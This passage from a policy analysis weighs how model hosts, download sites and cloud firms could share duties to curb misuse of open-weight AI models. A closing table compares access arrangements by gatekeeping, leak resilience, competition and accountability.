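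A company's options depend on the service it provides. One that runs the model can act on how customers use it, while a site that only offers downloads can remove a model or make it harder to find. Partnership on AI notes that the site's rules also work better on people who upload models than on people who download them, because uploaders have to log in. Cloud firms that rent out general-purpose computers may know who their customers are without knowing which models they run.

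These duties would cover a large share of Kimi K3 users, because few can afford to run the model themselves. They would miss most private use of the smaller gpt-oss model, which many people can run on their own machines. Since small models soon match the abilities of older large ones, hosts would be unable to monitor how people use a given capability within a few years at most.

A hosting site could check a model's documentation before accepting the upload. Partnership on AI warns that this would be awkward for projects that publish frequent revisions and could make the site more like a publisher than a neutral platform. Large cloud companies could afford these checks more easily than the small hosts that undercut Moonshot's price for K2.6. Limiting the strictest duties to the most dangerous models would protect some of that competition.

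The main weakness is that each company can assume another one is responsible. Partnership on AI cites research suggesting that responsibilities get overlooked in complicated supply chains. A rule could reduce the problem by specifying who must act on a report of misuse and how quickly, but it would not reach someone who runs a downloaded model on their own.

| Arrangement | Who holds the gate | What remains after a leak | Effect on competition | Who is accountable |
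|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | The developer, which chooses its model's zone | Action by hosts and defenders | Keeps open rivals in the market if their developers judge the models safe | The developer for the release; unsettled for modified copies |
| Antitrust trade | The laboratory and an independent evaluator, until publication | Little, since a leak amounts to an early release without review | More choice below the frontier, but possibly less rivalry at it | The laboratory for the schedule and the evaluator for approval |
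| Vetted downloads | Whoever approves the researchers | Penalties for the source, if anyone can identify it | Little benefit to businesses | Approved researchers and their institutions |
| Secure research environment | The operator | Control over accounts, but not over stolen weights | Little benefit to businesses | The operator and its named users |
| Shared duties | Hosts, cloud firms and application developers | Monitoring of hosted use and removal of known copies | Many suppliers, though compliance costs favour large ones | Each company for its own part, with gaps between them |
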